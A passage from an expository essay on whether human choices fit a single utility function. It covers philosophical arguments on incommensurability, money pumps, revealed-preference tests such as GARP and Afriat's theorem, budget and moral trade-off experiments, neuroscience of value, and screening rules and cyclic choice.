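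The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation, based on vagueness. He keeps one musical career fixed and lines up possible legal careers from worst to best. The musical career is better than those at the bottom and worse than those at the top. If exactly one legal career lies between these two groups, it is as good as the musical one. If several do, Broome holds that "better" is vague for them, as "bald" is for a man with thinning hair. For each of them, it is then neither true nor false that it is better than the musical career. *The small improvement argument*, a 2008 article in *Synthese*, contends that the careers case cannot distinguish such vagueness from incomparability. Someone who accepts step 3 may mean only that the improved legal career is not clearly better.

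Broome goes further and claims that vagueness rules out incommensurable options. His argument relies on a principle about comparisons to which critics have published several counterexamples, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on it. If vagueness does explain the careers case, each way of making "better" precise gives a complete ranking and therefore, in ordinary cases, a utility function. The scalar model then has the right structure, but no single function is correct, so an analyst would again report a range of functions.

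Only the explanation that people don't know how the options compare is compatible with a single utility function. Regan holds that, of any two fully described things, either one is better or they are precisely equal in value. Careers are complicated, so people who find neither of two careers better may have failed to work out the answer. A single function would then describe the options correctly, and hesitation or inconsistency would reflect people's errors in judging them.

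Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes a pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the original but still not better than the coffee. The drinker is the authority on what tastes good to them, so there seems to be nothing left to find out. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee fades before the drinker gets to the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses seen side by side.

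Her reply works well for tastes, but nobody can sample thirty years as a lawyer and thirty as a clarinettist. For cases like that, she describes a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, consulted widely and argued at length, and still concludes that neither has shown more talent than the other. Regan could insist that the members are all mistaken, but he would have to explain why careful judges so often make the same mistake. If ignorance is the explanation, people should also leave fewer options unranked as they learn more about them.

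Most of this debate is about which career is better, whereas a utility function describes which one a person prefers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par when reason permits someone to prefer either. On his account, a committed lawyer and a committed clarinettist could each have a complete ranking, in opposite orders, without either being mistaken. Two careers could therefore be incommensurable in value even if a scalar function fitted every individual's preferences. The small-improvement argument challenges the scalar model of choice only if it is about a person's own preferences, as Raiffa's version was.

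### Refusing to put a price on a friend

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs and criticises a separate argument by Raz. Suppose a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to end a friendship. Most people would refuse and resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks responding this way is part of being a friend, because social conventions give a direct sale a meaning that other choices lack. Someone who moves away for a better-paid job may lose the same friend for the same money without insulting anyone.

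Raz concludes that the people who refuse believe friendship and money are incomparable. If they thought the friendship worth no more than the money, they would hardly show it such respect by refusing. If they thought it worth more, they should be glad to buy friendships, but they recoil from that too. Raz also concludes that nobody without this belief can have friends. In his view, people who put a price on friendship make no mistake, but they have chosen a life without it. So whether friendship and money are comparable depends on the kind of life a person leads.

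Chang objects that someone can think a friendship is worth more than one dollar and still be a friend. She also points out that incomparability is symmetric, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable doesn't express any special regard for friendship. And she doubts that people would always refuse to buy friendship. If God offered a lonely person a past shared with a friend in exchange for their yacht, they might happily accept.

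Raz conceded that an ordinary ranking could produce both the refusal to sell a friendship and the refusal to buy one, if avoiding a direct exchange came first, having the friend second and having the money third. He denied that this ranking describes how people actually value the two, but his concession still matters if the aim is to predict choices. Suppose a friendship adds 5 to a person's utility, a certain sum of money adds 6, and any direct exchange of one for the other subtracts 20. The person won't sell the friendship, because 6 − 20 is less than 5, and won't buy one, because 5 − 20 is less than 6. Yet they will move away from the friend for a job that pays the same sum, because 6 is more than 5. This function fits the behaviour Raz describes by adding a single feature, whether the exchange is direct, and applying it to every choice, even though it gives the money more utility than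 the friendship.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people often have no good reason to compare two goods overall, and that such goods are therefore incommensurable. She says that someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship asks what they owe to each person, not which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that people regularly have practical reasons to compare such goods. For example, a charity with money for only one project may have to choose between a Bach concert and the display of a Picasso.

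### Outranking is not incomparability

Someone who refuses to sell a good at any price may be ranking it above any sum of money, rather than failing to rank the two. James Griffin, a philosopher of well-being, says that one good trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. He also describes a weaker relation, discontinuity, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of the other. He counts both as forms of incommensurability, but neither leaves a pair of options unranked.

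Trumping and incomparability differ in how a person responds to a small improvement. Suppose friendship trumps money for someone choosing between two jobs that are equally good for their friendships. If one job becomes even slightly better for friendship, they will choose it, whatever the other pays. Someone who cannot compare the two jobs may remain undecided after a similar improvement. A person who refuses without hesitation to give up a friend for any sum behaves more like someone for whom friendship trumps money.

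Pure trumping is probably as rare as strict priority for family time. Discontinuity is more plausible, and Person B's floor of 50 family hours has a similar structure. Under either relation, the two goods have no ordinary exchange rate, but the person can still rank the options.

### People choose anyway

Anyone offered both careers will end up in one of them or in neither, but Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that this does not show the person had already ranked them. People can decide without first reducing their goals to a single utility, for example by following a habit or tossing a coin. Edmonds also rejects the claim that the choice itself defines the utility function, calling it circular because the function was supposed to explain the choice.

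He illustrates the point with chess players, who judge a position by the number of pieces, the advance of the pawns, control of the centre and the time left. How they trade these off depends on the position and the opponent, so he thinks the trade-offs result from the decision rather than explain it. The example is weaker than he suggests, because all four indicators matter for their effect on a single quantity, the chance of winning. Like Simon's house seller, the players may be using a changing rule of thumb to pursue one fixed goal.

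The better reply to the objection is that picking an option does not show a preference for it. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. If her preferences are complete, her choice shows that she finds the pie at least as good, but it doesn't show this if the desserts are on a par. A second choice may tell an observer more. Suppose Alice prefers pie with cream to plain pie. On Monday she picks plain pie over sorbet, and on Tuesday she picks sorbet over pie with cream. To fit both choices, a fixed scalar function would have to score plain pie at least as high as sorbet and sorbet at least as high as pie with cream, which is impossible because pie with cream must score higher than plain pie. If Alice doesn't rank sorbet against either pie, her choices don't conflict with her preferences. A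 careless slip on Tuesday would produce the same record, so the observer would need to see the pattern repeated.

A choice can create the preference that seems to explain it. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so gain a reason to stay with it. A clarinettist who has committed to music in this way may turn down legal jobs for decades. Those refusals would fit a utility function, but the function would not show whether the clarinettist ranked the careers before choosing.

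### Swapping step by step for something worse

A sequence of choices like Alice's can cost money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, by showing how people who violate it can lose money for nothing. His opening example is a case of circular preferences. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar, but can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Starting with one lump, the drinker will swap it for three, swap three for two, and then pay a small sum to get one lump back.

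Incomplete preferences create a similar risk. Suppose someone has three job offers: a legal post at $101,000, a legal post at $100,000, and a place in an orchestra. They prefer the better-paid legal post to the other but can't rank the orchestra against either.

1. They hold the $101,000 offer and can swap it for the orchestra. They prefer neither, so nothing in their preferences rules out the swap.
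2. They now hold the orchestra offer and can swap it for the $100,000 legal post. Again they prefer neither, and they swap.
3. They end with a post that is worse, by their own ranking, than the one they started with. If they now pay $500 to get the $101,000 offer back, they are where they began with $500 less.

The coffee drinker wants to make every swap, while the job-seeker is free to make the first two but could also refuse them. The example therefore shows only that a person with incomplete preferences can lose out, not that they will.

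The job-seeker can avoid ending up worse off by never settling for an option worse than one they have already turned down. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this rule. It argues against the claim that anyone who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a plan that is worse than another available one. Under the rule, the job-seeker may take the orchestra place but must then refuse the $100,000 post, because they have turned down $101,000 for the same work. They keep the orchestra place, which is no worse than what they started with. Broome makes much the same point about careers, saying that someone who chooses music over a good legal career has already chosen it over a worse one.

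A drawback of the rule is that the job-seeker has to remember past offers, because their present options alone no longer determine what they may do. Two people with identical preferences may both hold the orchestra place and receive the $100,000 offer. The one who once turned down $101,000 must refuse it, while the other may accept. An observer who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that this person prefers the orchestra. A utility function could cover both people if it scored whole histories of offers instead of jobs, but it would then make fewer predictions, as happens with any finer description of the options.

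The rule also depends only on past offers. Suppose the job-seeker starts with the $100,000 post and could swap it for the orchestra, and then swap the orchestra for the $101,000 post. If they decline the first swap, they keep the worse legal job, and the rule permits this because nobody has yet offered them the better one. To avoid this, they must plan ahead and reject any series of choices that ends in something worse than another series would. Complete preferences can require the same planning, since someone who ranks the orchestra below both legal jobs must also look ahead to accept the first swap.

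The rule is harder to apply when people change their minds. Suppose the job-seeker joins the orchestra, comes to hate it, and now definitely prefers law at $100,000. Read literally, the rule still forbids the move because they once refused $101,000. Broome would allow it, provided they disown the earlier choice. They end up worse off than they could have been, but he doesn't think that is irrational in itself. With this exception, however, an observer can't always tell whether someone who returns to law at the lower salary has broken the rule or changed their mind.

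## Budget experiments that test for a single utility function

When a shopper can afford either of two baskets of food and buys one, economists infer that the shopper likes it at least as much as the other. They call this inference revealed preference. If a shopper's purchases don't contradict one another, a single utility function can account for all of them. Experimenters have also tested for such contradictions in the choices of Dutch households dividing tokens between accounts and of Americans judging how many civilians an army may kill to save soldiers.

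### Two shopping trips that contradict each other

A shopper spends $12 a week on apples and oranges. Between the first week and the second, the two prices change places.

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 oranges | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 oranges | $9 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the other basket for $9 and spent the remaining $3 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, they must strictly prefer the basket they took. In week 2 they bought the basket they had rejected, even though the one they chose in week 1 would have cost only $9. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

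The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. A person reveals X to be at least as good as Y by buying X when Y costs no more. If they also reveal Y to be at least as good as Z, the two comparisons form a chain from X to Z. They violate GARP if a chain of any length runs from X to Z but they also bought Z when X cost less. Chains matter because, with three or more goods, purchases can form a cycle even though no two of them conflict.

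### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more of something will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved, in effect, the converse, that if a finite list of purchases contains no violation, some utility function fits all of them. At least one such function is continuous, rises with every good and is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities.

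The proof constructs the function. For each purchase t, one looks for a utility level U(t) and a positive number λ(t) such that, for every other purchase s,

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent at t)

Here λ(t) is the shadow price of the budget at t, the extra utility that one more dollar would have brought. Such numbers exist exactly when the purchases satisfy GARP. The score of any other bundle is the smallest value of the right-hand side across all the purchases when that bundle replaces s.

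A second shopper faces the same prices and buys 8 apples and 2 oranges in week 1, then 2 apples and 8 oranges in week 2. Each basket costs $12 in its own week and would have cost $18 in the other, so the choices don't show which basket the shopper prefers. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequality, since 0 is less than 18 − 12. The utility of a apples and o oranges is then the smaller of a + 2o − 12 and 2a + o − 12. The week 1 basket has a utility of 0, the smaller of 0 and 6. No other basket the shopper could afford that week has a higher utility, because the first expression is 0 or less for all of them. The same holds for week 2 with the expressions reversed.

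The theorem gives a continuous function for any finite record of Person B's weeks, even though B's preferences jump at the floor of 50 family hours. Budget data therefore cannot show that a person has such a jump or a strict priority.

### Measuring how far choices fall short

One careless purchase is enough to violate GARP, so economists usually report how serious the violations are. Afriat proposed an efficiency index for this. It uses a fraction e and treats X as at least as good as Y only if Y cost no more than e times what the person spent on X. Lowering e removes inferences, starting with those where Y cost almost as much as X. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear, so a fully consistent person scores 1.

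For the first shopper, each rejected basket would have cost $9 of the $12 budget. The contradiction lasts until e falls to 9/12, so the index is 0.75. The shopper's choices were roughly as wasteful as throwing away up to a quarter of the budget.

Someone can score below 1 without being careless. For example, Person D, whose weight on family time is unsettled between ½ and 2, could make the following choices.

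1. At a wage of $20 with no gift, D takes 65 family hours and $700.
2. At a wage of $10 with a $400 gift, D takes 50 family hours and $900.

D does not prefer any available week to either of these. Yet each family hour costs D an hour's wage, so at the first wage D spent $2,000 in total on time and income when the second combination would have cost $1,900. At the second wage D spent $1,400 when the first combination would have cost $1,350. D's choices therefore violate GARP, with an index of about 0.96, and an observer would probably attribute the violation to a mistake.

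It must also be possible to fail the test. If Person A or Person B has no income except wages, a raise increases their income in any week that includes some work, so the old and new budgets never cross. Someone who chose their hours at random would then pass, however many raises the economist observed. Experimenters therefore use budgets that cross often and compare their subjects with simulated people who choose at random.

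### Tokens in Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave the test to members of the general population. They sampled 1,182 households in the Netherlands, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the study. Each subject made 25 decisions on a computer, each time dividing tokens between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance, so subjects chose between balancing the accounts and gambling on one.

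The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round because Choi and colleagues had the computer draw each budget line at random. The most a subject could put into either account was never above 100 tokens, and it was at least 50 for one or both accounts. One line might offer 100 blue tokens, 50 red ones or any mixture in between, so that getting each red token meant giving up two blue ones. On the next line, getting each blue token might mean giving up more than one red. Lines drawn this way cross often, which gives an inconsistent subject many chances to violate GARP.

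Consistency varied widely, both between and within social groups. Choi and colleagues found higher scores among people with higher incomes, people with more education, and men. Subjects who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency lived in households with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This association remained when the economists controlled for measures related to people's constraints and preferences, but the correlation cannot show that consistent choices made anyone richer.

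They treat consistency as a measure of decision quality, which is reasonable only up to a point. A subject who put every token into the blue account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1. On a line offering 50 blue tokens or 100 red ones, this subject would accept an even chance of 50 tokens when the same chance of 100 was available. A score on one task also need not carry over to others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, a 2025 paper, examines this question using both scanner data and experiments.

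### Civilians and soldiers

A choice is a harder test of the single scale when one of the goods, unlike tokens, seems wrong to trade. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) describes a budget experiment based on a moral dilemma in which a country is certain to win a war and has to decide how to end it. Conventional fighting spares the enemy's civilians but kills many soldiers on both sides. Bombing cities kills civilians but saves soldiers by bringing an earlier surrender. The country can also combine the two.

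In one scenario, fighting on would kill 6 million soldiers, and sacrificing 4 million civilians would save them all. Respondents picked the outcome that felt morally right from five options, ranging from no civilian deaths to 4 million. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed, here 1.5, plays the role of a relative price in a consumer's budget. The psychologists used 21 scenarios, varying this ratio from 1.17 to 7 and the number of soldiers at risk from 2 million to 7 million. Fifteen scenarios offered at least one compromise that killed some civilians and some soldiers, and the other six offered only the two extremes.

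The respondents were 1,745 American adults, recruited online in 2016 and paid $1 each. Everyone judged all 21 scenarios twice. In the baseline version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had conscripted the soldiers. In the other version, 845 respondents were told that the civilians had supported the war, and the remaining 900 were told that the soldiers had volunteered.

Of the respondents, 71% chose a compromise in at least one version. Few of them did so by accident, since 85% compromised three times or more, and their average was 8.8 out of 15. Respondents also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death would save more of them.

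Guzmán and colleagues use one respondent to illustrate how a set of such judgments can violate GARP. All figures are in millions of lives.

1. In one scenario the respondent spares 2 civilians and saves 2 soldiers, when they could have spared 1 and saved 4.
2. Sparing 1 and saving 4 is better than sparing 1 and saving 3, since it saves an extra million soldiers at no cost.
3. In a second scenario the respondent spares 1 and saves 3, when they could have spared none and saved 7.
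4. In a third they spare none and save 7, when they could have spared 2 and saved 3.
5. Sparing 2 and saving 3 is better than the outcome in step 1, again by a million soldiers.

The chain returns to its starting point, so the respondent has revealed the first outcome to be better than itself. The psychologists count one contradiction for each of the ten pairs among the five outcomes and one for each outcome compared with itself, so three judgments produce 15 violations. A respondent could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 scenarios.

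The table gives the results for the baseline version, along with three kinds of simulated respondent.

| | Never violated GARP | Seven violations or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Respondents who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Perfect maximisers who make one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated people who match the average response to each scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
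| Random responders | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of respondents had no violations. The fourth row matters more than the last because its simulated people react to the price as the sample did on average, yet contradict themselves dozens of times. Real respondents must therefore have been connecting their judgments in some other way as well. They even did better than simulated maximisers who make one mistake.

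The psychologists then fitted a utility function to the average answers. It gives civilian lives a weight between 0 and 1 and soldiers' lives the remainder. The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the baseline, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. With 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the fitted functions imply saving about 2.9 million, 3.6 million and 1.6 million soldiers respectively. These weights describe an imaginary average respondent. If half of a group would spare every civilian and the other half would spare none, the group's average would also be moderate, though none of its members would accept a compromise.

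### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In his theory, the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while slower reasoning adds up the lives at stake. Fiery Cushman and Greene had suggested that the alarm is absolute, so people cannot weigh it against other considerations. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test. If it were right, people facing the war dilemma would switch between the extreme options and choose a middle one only by mistake.

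In a letter to the journal, Greene (2023) objected that his theory does not deny that people can make compromise judgments. He pointed to his earlier work, in which emotional aversion and the count of lives both contribute to one overall judgment. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had missed their main point, that people's compromises satisfied GARP. They argued that Greene's integrated version doesn't specify how many civilians should die in a given scenario and includes no process that would keep a long series of compromises consistent.

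The reply is fair to the theory as Greene had stated it, and the frequency of compromises counts heavily against an absolute demand not to kill civilians. It is less clear that only a mind that computes a best option could have made such consistent choices. Guzmán and colleagues rule out deliberate reasoning because a respondent would have to keep up to 435 earlier comparisons in mind, and they say that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP.

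A fixed floor passes the test even though it is an inflexible rule. Suppose a respondent always spares exactly one million civilians and then saves as many soldiers as possible, which requires remembering only that rule. All 15 scenarios with intermediate options include such an outcome, so this person makes 15 compromises. Their 21 chosen outcomes differ only in the number of soldiers saved. They always choose the highest number the floor allows, so their judgments never contradict each other and they commit no violations.

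### Consistency without willingness to trade

Someone who would not sacrifice one civilian to save any number of soldiers also gets a perfect score by sparing every civilian in every scenario. Their ranking is lexicographic, with soldiers' lives only breaking ties. In the war experiment, 367 people gave the same extreme answer to all 21 scenarios in both versions, and they are counted among those who never violated GARP. Their answers don't show whether they would trade at a ratio outside the range offered.

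Person B passes in the same way. As long as the budget allows B to meet the floor, B's weeks differ only in income, and B always takes the highest income available. Person A, who trades income against family time at every level, also passes. A GARP score therefore cannot distinguish the two people, even when budgets cross.

Respondents' trade-offs can be seen in how their choices change with the number of soldiers each civilian death saves. With 6 million soldiers at risk, a respondent who always spares one million civilians would save 4 million soldiers if each civilian death saved 1.2 of them, 3 million if it saved three, and none if it saved six. The share of soldiers saved would therefore fall as each civilian death saved more of them, but in the experiment it rose. Many respondents must therefore have been trading civilians against soldiers in some way, and this is better evidence of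 trade-offs than their high GARP scores. However, they were only making judgments. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and a person may think an outcome morally right without being willing to bring it about.

A high score also depends on what the experimenter assumes about people's goals. Any choices by someone indifferent between all outcomes would fit a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Choices can fail the test only because experimenters assume that more lives saved, or more tokens, are always better. Because of this assumption, a person who stops caring about a good beyond a certain amount may violate GARP despite having a clear and complete ranking.

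### Weights that depend on who consented

Nearly four in five respondents changed their judgments when the civilians or soldiers had consented to the war. The numbers of lives on offer were the same in both versions, so no single function of those numbers fits both sets of answers. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary function for each situation and discards it afterwards. About half of those who changed their judgments had no violations in either version, which suggests that they were consistent within each one.

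Another option is to keep one utility function but describe the options more fully. A conscript and a volunteer can count as different goods, just as the last apple in a basket differs from one taken when others remain. A single function still rules out some choices under this description. If the numbers stay the same, someone who thinks that consent makes a death more acceptable should never sacrifice fewer civilians because the civilians supported the war, or more because the soldiers volunteered. In the experiment, 69% of respondents never broke this pattern in 21 comparisons, compared with fewer than 1% of simulated people who matched the average answers.

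The two accounts differ over a case that the experiment left out, in which the civilians had supported the war and the soldiers had volunteered. The ratio of civilian to soldier weight is 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56, in the baseline, 0.96 when only the civilians are willing, and 4 when only the soldiers are. If a single function gives each kind of person a fixed weight across all these cases, the ratio when both are willing must be 0.96 × 4 / 1.56, or about 2.46, which corresponds to a civilian weight of 0.71. If people build a new function for each situation, the weight could take any value.

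Without such a test, shifting weights are weak evidence against a single function, because the cases really do differ in consent. The evidence would be much stronger if people changed their judgments when an experimenter described the same deaths in different words. An economist could treat the wording as part of each option, but would then have little basis for predicting the effect of a new wording.

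### Looking for the scale in the brain

Some neuroscientists have looked directly for a single utility scale. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz tested whether monkeys choose as if they maximise utility by offering them bundles of two drinks, since experimenters can vary the amount of each drink independently and deliver both together. If a monkey chooses a bundle with more of one drink as often as a bundle with more of the other, the two lie on the same indifference curve, a line joining bundles that the animal likes equally. The slope of the curve is the rate at which the monkey will give up one drink for more of the other.

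*Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* combined this task with electrode recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, in two macaques. The signals followed the indifference curves, so bundles that the animal liked equally produced matching signals even when their composition differed. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* used the same design with people, who chose between pairs of milkshakes that varied in fat and sugar and drank what they had chosen.

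Results like these support the claim that the brain converts goods into a common currency, a single quantity that it compares across options. Levy and Glimcher defended the idea in a 2012 review, and brain imaging has since added to the evidence. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery, with the lottery either shown or described aloud. Activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, tracked the lottery's value in both cases. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could also decode value in the spoken ones. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review sceptical of the common currency, reports an experiment in which the same area tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. People readily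 trade money, drinks and pictures, so these findings leave open whether a common scale extends to friendships or civilian lives.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not ordinarily compute values in a common currency. In an early recording study, neurons that seemed to encode the value of a reward responded weakly to it when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Neurons that signalled which option the animal preferred would respond this way, but a reward's value in a common currency should stay the same whatever the alternative. Defenders of common-currency values can reply that neurons have a limited range of responses and adjust it to the options available. Other recordings found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv judge that most of the evidence favours signals that depend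 on the alternatives.

They also show how an animal could learn to choose well without storing the value of each option. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In one standard learning method, a component called the actor stores only a tendency to take each action, which rises when the result is better than expected and falls when it is worse. After enough practice, the tendencies may settle at 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then always gets 3 drops, but the tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

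People sometimes choose as this account predicts. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv describe, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. The experimenters then paired the worse rewarding option with the better punishing one. People tended to choose the punishing option, which had been the correct choice in its original pair. Someone who had stored each option's value on a single scale would have chosen the rewarding option.

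Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* found that the values encoded there influence choice, while *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from switching off the medial part. Both findings can hold if the values that influence choice are encoded in another part. The dispute has continued, and *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, published in 2026, argues that behaviour, reaction times and computational models all support a single scale of value.

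People can choose consistently without valuing their options on a common scale. The respondent who always spares one million civilians, for example, satisfies GARP without scoring anything. Afriat's theorem shows only that a utility function can describe consistent choices, but *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a 2015 primer, treats a common scale as mathematically necessary for them. Hayden and Niv add that experimenters infer value from choices, so any brain signal that influences choice, including signals of attention or of the coming movement, will correlate with the inferred value.

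Hayden and Niv propose a more demanding test. An animal learns that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.10 ml, and then sees two of the 0.05 ml pictures together for the first time. If its neurons encode value, they should respond to the pair much as they do to the single 0.10 ml picture, because the total amount of juice is the same. If they encode the identity of the pictures, there is no reason to expect similar responses. As far as Hayden and Niv knew in 2021, nobody had tried this test.

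## Experiments in which people screen options or decline to rank them

A shopper who passes GARP, the consistency test for budget choices, may be trading goods off, securing a minimum amount of one good, or giving one good absolute priority. Experimenters can learn more by finding out which options people rule out before comparing the rest, by looking for cycles in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or by letting people leave two options unranked.

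### Cut-offs before trade-offs

In most statistical models of shopping, a product's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, so shoppers will buy almost any camera if its price is low enough. Under a conjunctive screening rule, by contrast, the shopper sets cut-offs for several features, drops every camera that fails any of them, and weighs up only those that remain. A disjunctive screening rule keeps any camera that passes at least one cut-off.

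Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, modelled shoppers who screen cameras before choosing one. A conjunctive rule keeps a camera only if every feature it checks is acceptable, a disjunctive rule keeps it if at least one is, and a compensatory rule keeps it if its overall score is high enough. The shopper never picks a camera that fails the screen, whatever its price. Each camera that passes gets a score with a random part, so the shopper usually, but not always, picks the best one. Gilbride and Allenby applied the model to a conjoint study, in which respondents choose among product descriptions with different features and prices. Conjunctive rules fitted the choices better than disjunctive ones.

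Choices that fit a screening rule can also fit a smooth utility function. Suppose a buyer chooses a $300 camera with 4× zoom over a $100 camera with 3×, and also over a $320 camera with 6×. A fixed value for each step of zoom can't explain both choices, because the first would make a step worth at least $200 and the second would make two steps worth at most $20. The rule "at least 4×, then the cheapest" fits both. As with Person B's floor of family time, a smooth utility function also fits, in this case one that rises steeply up to 4× and hardly at all afterwards.

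People may also screen just to save effort. In elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a shopper removes options feature by feature until one is left, without trading features off. Gilbride and Allenby's follow-up, *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, compared this theory with a model that gives an economic reason for screening on particular features. On data from a commercial conjoint study, the economic model did better than elimination by aspects and about as well as an equivalent conjunctive rule. A shopper who has learned that cameras below 4× are rarely worth buying can skip them and lose little. This habit should fade when there are only two cameras to compare or when a mistake would be expensive, but a limit that the shopper cares about should remain in both cases.

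### Choices that run in a circle

Screening options by a fixed cut-off is compatible with a single ranking as long as some option passes, but screening them by a criterion that only compares them with each other may not be.

| Route | Time stuck in traffic | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 14 km |
| B | 20 minutes | 10 km |
| C | 12 minutes | 12 km |

A commuter who refuses to spend more than 15 minutes in traffic, and otherwise takes the shortest route, ranks C above A and both above B. Another commuter has no fixed limit, and compares routes by time in traffic first, then by length if those times differ by less than ten minutes.

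1. When only A and B are open, A saves 15 minutes in traffic, so the commuter takes A.
2. When only B and C are open, the difference is 8 minutes, so the commuter takes B, which is shorter.
3. When only C and A are open, the difference is 7 minutes, so the commuter takes C, which is shorter.

These choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. When all three routes are open, the commuter eliminates B because A has lighter traffic, then takes C because it is shorter than A. If A is closed, however, the commuter takes B over C.

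The example adapts one by Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, who study people who apply two criteria in a fixed order. This can be a sensible procedure. An arbitrator might throw out any settlement if another is better for someone and worse for nobody, then pick the fairest of the rest. The arbitrator's choices can also run in a circle. This happens because the first criterion leaves some pairs unranked. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales*, show that circles remain possible even if the first criterion is transitive and the second is a standard preference.

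Applying two criteria in a fixed order still rules out many patterns of choice. With three routes there are 24 possible patterns, since the commuter takes one of three routes when all are open and one of two from each of the three pairs. A single ranking without ties allows 6 of these, and two criteria in a fixed order allow 12. In the other 12, the commuter chooses one route over each of the others in pairs, but not when all three are open. The procedure can't produce these patterns because neither criterion could eliminate such a route.

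Circular preferences are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 study by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of subjects showed at least one circle among only three options. In a 2001 study of gray jays, every bird preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the single raisin to the three.

In a classic 1969 experiment, Tversky offered students pairs of gambles. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Tversky expected the students to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the better chance. Several did both, so their choices went in a circle. He had selected his eight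 subjects because they showed signs of this behaviour in a preliminary session, so the experiment cannot show how common it is.

Tversky's subjects faced the same pairs of gambles many times and didn't always choose the same way, so he had to work with frequencies. These frequencies can form a cycle even when each of the person's rankings is transitive. Suppose someone ranks the gambles A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. They will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

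A stricter test uses the fact that a transitive ranking without ties can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The frequencies of these three choices therefore cannot add up to more than 2, however often the ranking changes. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober applied this approach to Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with transitive preferences. This seriously weakens the evidence for circular preferences, but it doesn't support a fixed utility function, because the explanation relies on a ranking that changes from one trial to the next.

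### Telling a tie from a missing preference

As in the small-improvement argument, a small bonus can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has no ranking of them. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that used this idea. Subjects could commit at once to either a lottery or a sum of cash and receive a small bonus, or they could wait a week and then choose between the two without the bonus. Some gave up the bonus to wait.

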